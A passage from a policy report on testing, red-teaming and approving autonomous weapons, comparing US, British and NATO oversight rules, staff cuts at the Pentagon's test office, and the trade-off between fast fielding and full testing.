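| Longer or wider authority to attack without a link | Attacks on the time and area limits |
| Unintended engagement or near miss | A reproduction of the event, then of similar ones |
| Six months without any of these | A short standard set of attacks |

Weekly software updates would overwhelm any team that had to repeat every test. Most of the first check can run automatically overnight in simulation. The team then flies only the cases the change could have affected, and runs the full campaign only for major changes.

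If engineers compare each version only with the one before, ten updates may each look minor even though the tenth version behaves quite differently from the one the red team attacked. They should instead compare each version with the last fully tested one. Somebody outside the programme should also decide whether a change is minor, because the programme manager pays for the retest.

The manual also tells testers to support ways for a fielded system that performs badly to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. A system that has lost its link cannot download the earlier version, so it has to carry a copy. The earlier version may contain a fault that the update repaired, and an opponent who knows this may try to force the system to return to that version. The red team should therefore attack the earlier version as well.

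### British and NATO practice

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its own rules on "dependable" AI, Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, in November 2024. They cover AI across defence, not only in weapons, so they include surveillance drones and headquarters software that the US directive leaves out. They treat testing as continuous throughout a system's life, call for scrutiny in proportion to risk, and require the main parts of the ministry to appoint senior officers who answer for responsible AI.

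The British approach depends more on the judgement of those officers, while the US directive specifies who must approve a weapon and when. The American method makes skipped steps easier to spot, but a weapon can fall outside it because of how officials classify it. A British buyer who wants an independent red team with the power to delay fielding should write that requirement into the project's plan.

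NATO does not approve its members' weapons, but it can agree common standards and arrange exercises. Its revised AI strategy of July 2024 called for an alliance-wide arrangement for testing AI. Two members can still buy the same munition and make opposite decisions about what it does when it loses its link, which is a problem if they fight side by side. They can at least tell each other which rule their version follows.

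Only a national rule can oblige a NATO member to withdraw or repair equipment that fails in NATO exercises, such as those in Estonia and off Portugal in 2025.

### Fewer people to enforce the rules

US test rules depend on an independent office to enforce them. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves test plans for the largest programmes and for others on an oversight list. In May 2025 the defense secretary ordered the office to cut its staff and any work the law did not require. Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, according to Senator Warren's office (2026), which cites the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows a partial recovery, to 45 posts in January 2026.

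The oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Staff told GAO that they each had more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know, and that troops were more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". Staff have an interest in saying that their office needs more people, but the size of the cuts is documented, and GAO also concluded that the office had less capacity. The changes also streamlined some of the office's processes.

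Independent oversight is thinnest where new autonomous weapons are likely to appear. The Pentagon's "middle tier" route lets programmes skip some of the usual steps to field equipment sooner. In February 2026 the independent test office's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office had received $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of them, and some of its staff feared that the armed services could use the route to avoid certain tests. The directive's testing requirements still apply to any of the other 95 or so efforts that involve autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons, but the office does not approve their test plans.

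The Pentagon's separate arrangements for responsible AI have similar problems. GAO's October 2026 report on them, *Artificial Intelligence*, counts 378 reported uses of AI across the department. The division in charge had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council meant to help different parts of the department solve shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. GAO recommended that the department define the council's duties and deal with the staff shortage, and the Pentagon agreed.

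For the same review, GAO surveyed officials on ten AI projects, including automatic target recognition. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* gives the results.

| Answer | Officials, out of ten | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Their team had identified risks in operational use | 6 | Encouraging if the team acted on them, since every real system has some |
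| Requirements did not align with the department's responsible AI tenets | 4 | Testers may have no written requirement to test against |
| They did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment | 3 | Nobody may notice the changes that should trigger a retest |

Ten projects out of 378 are too few to show how common these problems are, especially since GAO selected them and some were at an early stage. Most had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets, which come from a non-binding memorandum. The third answer is the most worrying for fail-safe behaviour because the directive makes monitoring a condition of fielding for weapons that need senior review, and a project that has not planned for monitoring will have trouble adding it at the end.

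The pace is unlikely to slow. Vincent reports that the Autonomous Warfare Command is due to start operating by 1 October 2027. The milestones she reports cover careers, legal authority and the choice of a commander, but not testing.

### The case for speed

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued in January 2026 that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". His 28 September memorandum on counter-drone systems sets out procedures based on this view. The trade publication ExecutiveGov describes the memorandum's main rules.

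Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation. If testing indicates low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals while the remaining paperwork continues. They must use results that another service or agency already has. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same use of the same system unless a material change creates new risk. Lawyers should complete weapon reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need.

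The argument behind these rules is serious. Soldiers die while a working defence sits in a warehouse awaiting approval, and accident investigators don't attribute those deaths to the delay. Long tests also lose value when the enemy changes frequencies or tactics every few weeks, because a weapon that passes in autumn has been tested against the jammers used in spring. Combat also provides evidence that test ranges cannot.

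The memorandum is less radical than its tone suggests. Interim approval still depends on some testing, and a delivered system does not count as a success until operators have the training and permissions to use it safely. The memorandum's weakness is that the rules ExecutiveGov lists require a signature for a refusal but mention none for an approval, which gives a nervous official a personal reason to approve.

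### The case for gates

Supporters of gates, who can point to the Fire Scout and Patriot failures, reply that untested lost-link behaviour is likely to fail the first time a unit needs it. By then an enemy may be jamming many units at once, and engineers may struggle to repair thousands of fielded weapons whose links are under attack.

Removing tests may save less time than its supporters hope. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the Pentagon still struggles to deliver technology quickly, and suggested that insisting on mature technology could help. An earlier review, covered in MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*, found that leading companies involve testers early and test repeatedly, but that Pentagon policy for its main buying routes largely did not reflect these practices. The Pentagon accepted seven of that review's 13 recommendations, partly accepted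 five and rejected one. These findings come mostly from large programmes and may apply less well to a drone designed in a few months.

An invented example shows what the two sides need to settle. A base loses one person a week to drones that a new interceptor would stop. The interceptor may have a serious fault that would kill 30 people, perhaps by bringing down a friendly transport aircraft, before anyone withdrew it. A full test takes eight weeks and finds any such fault, while a two-week test finds it three times in four. Any fault found can be repaired immediately.

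| Chance of a serious fault | Expected deaths if fielded at once | After a two-week test | After a full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 | 2.4 | 8 |
| 10% | 3 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 40% | 12 | 5 | 8 |
| 90% | 27 | 8.8 | 8 |

The short test is the best choice when the chance of a fault is between about 9% and 80%. Below that range, the base should field the interceptor at once, and above it, the full test is worth the wait. The result changes if nobody is attacking the base, because delay then does almost no harm. It also changes for a munition that searches for targets over a town, because bystanders there bear the risk and get none of the protection.

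People who favour faster fielding tend to assume that a fault is unlikely, and people who favour mandatory testing tend to assume that one is likely, but neither side has published a figure. Judging by past accidents, a 5% chance of a fault seems optimistic for untested lost-link software, so at least a short red-team test before fielding seems justified even in an emergency.

### Ways to field sooner without skipping the red team

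A time-limited approval lets a unit use a system while testing continues. The time limit works only if renewal requires new evidence, since an approval that renews automatically every 90 days is effectively permanent. The expiry date should be enforced through orders and stock control rather than the weapon's own clock. Otherwise, an opponent who falsified satellite time could make every weapon on the front expire at once.

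Restricted use keeps a system out of conditions in which it has not passed testing. Operators cannot reliably follow a restriction such as "only with a working link", because the enemy decides when the link fails. Designers therefore have to build in a lost-link state in which the weapon starts no attacks. Commanders can more easily apply restrictions on location, such as keeping an uncrewed vessel out of shipping lanes until it has passed a traffic test.

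Red teams attached to combat units can copy a new enemy jammer within days and try it on the unit's own drones, under conditions that a test range will not reproduce for months. But they work for a commander who needs the drones tomorrow, and they may have time for only a handful of trials. They should send every result, including failed attacks, to an independent office as well as to the commander. They also need to know that the directive bars commanders from modifying a weapon so that it falls outside the exemptions unless it has specific approval. Without that approval, a unit may not respond to jamming by letting a semi-autonomous drone choose its own targets.

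Reusing another organisation's results saves the most time when the system, software version, use and threat are all the same. If an army has flown 299 successful trials of a drone over farmland, an air force with the same version can rely on those results over similar farmland. It needs new trials before using the drone over a city or against a different jammer. The counter-drone memorandum permits a repeat safety review only after a "material change", and approvers should read this to include a change in what the enemy does. Reuse also spreads mistakes, because one weak test can support approvals in five organisations. The receiving organisation can reduce this risk by repeating a few of the hardest attacks itself.

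The right combination depends on the system and on who is in danger while it waits.

| System | Possible early approval | What has to wait for the full campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance drone | 90 days' use, after a short test of its return and landing rules | Flights over cities without a link |
| Loitering munition | Attacks on vehicles an operator has selected, which end if the track breaks | Searching for targets without a link |
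| Defensive interceptor | Use with a crew beside the launcher | Firing under advance authority with no crew in contact |
| Uncrewed vessel | Patrols in closed waters with weapons locked | Operation near shipping, or in groups on one network |
| Decision-support software | Use beside the existing manual process, with staff comparing the two | Recommendations to strike while some feeds are down |
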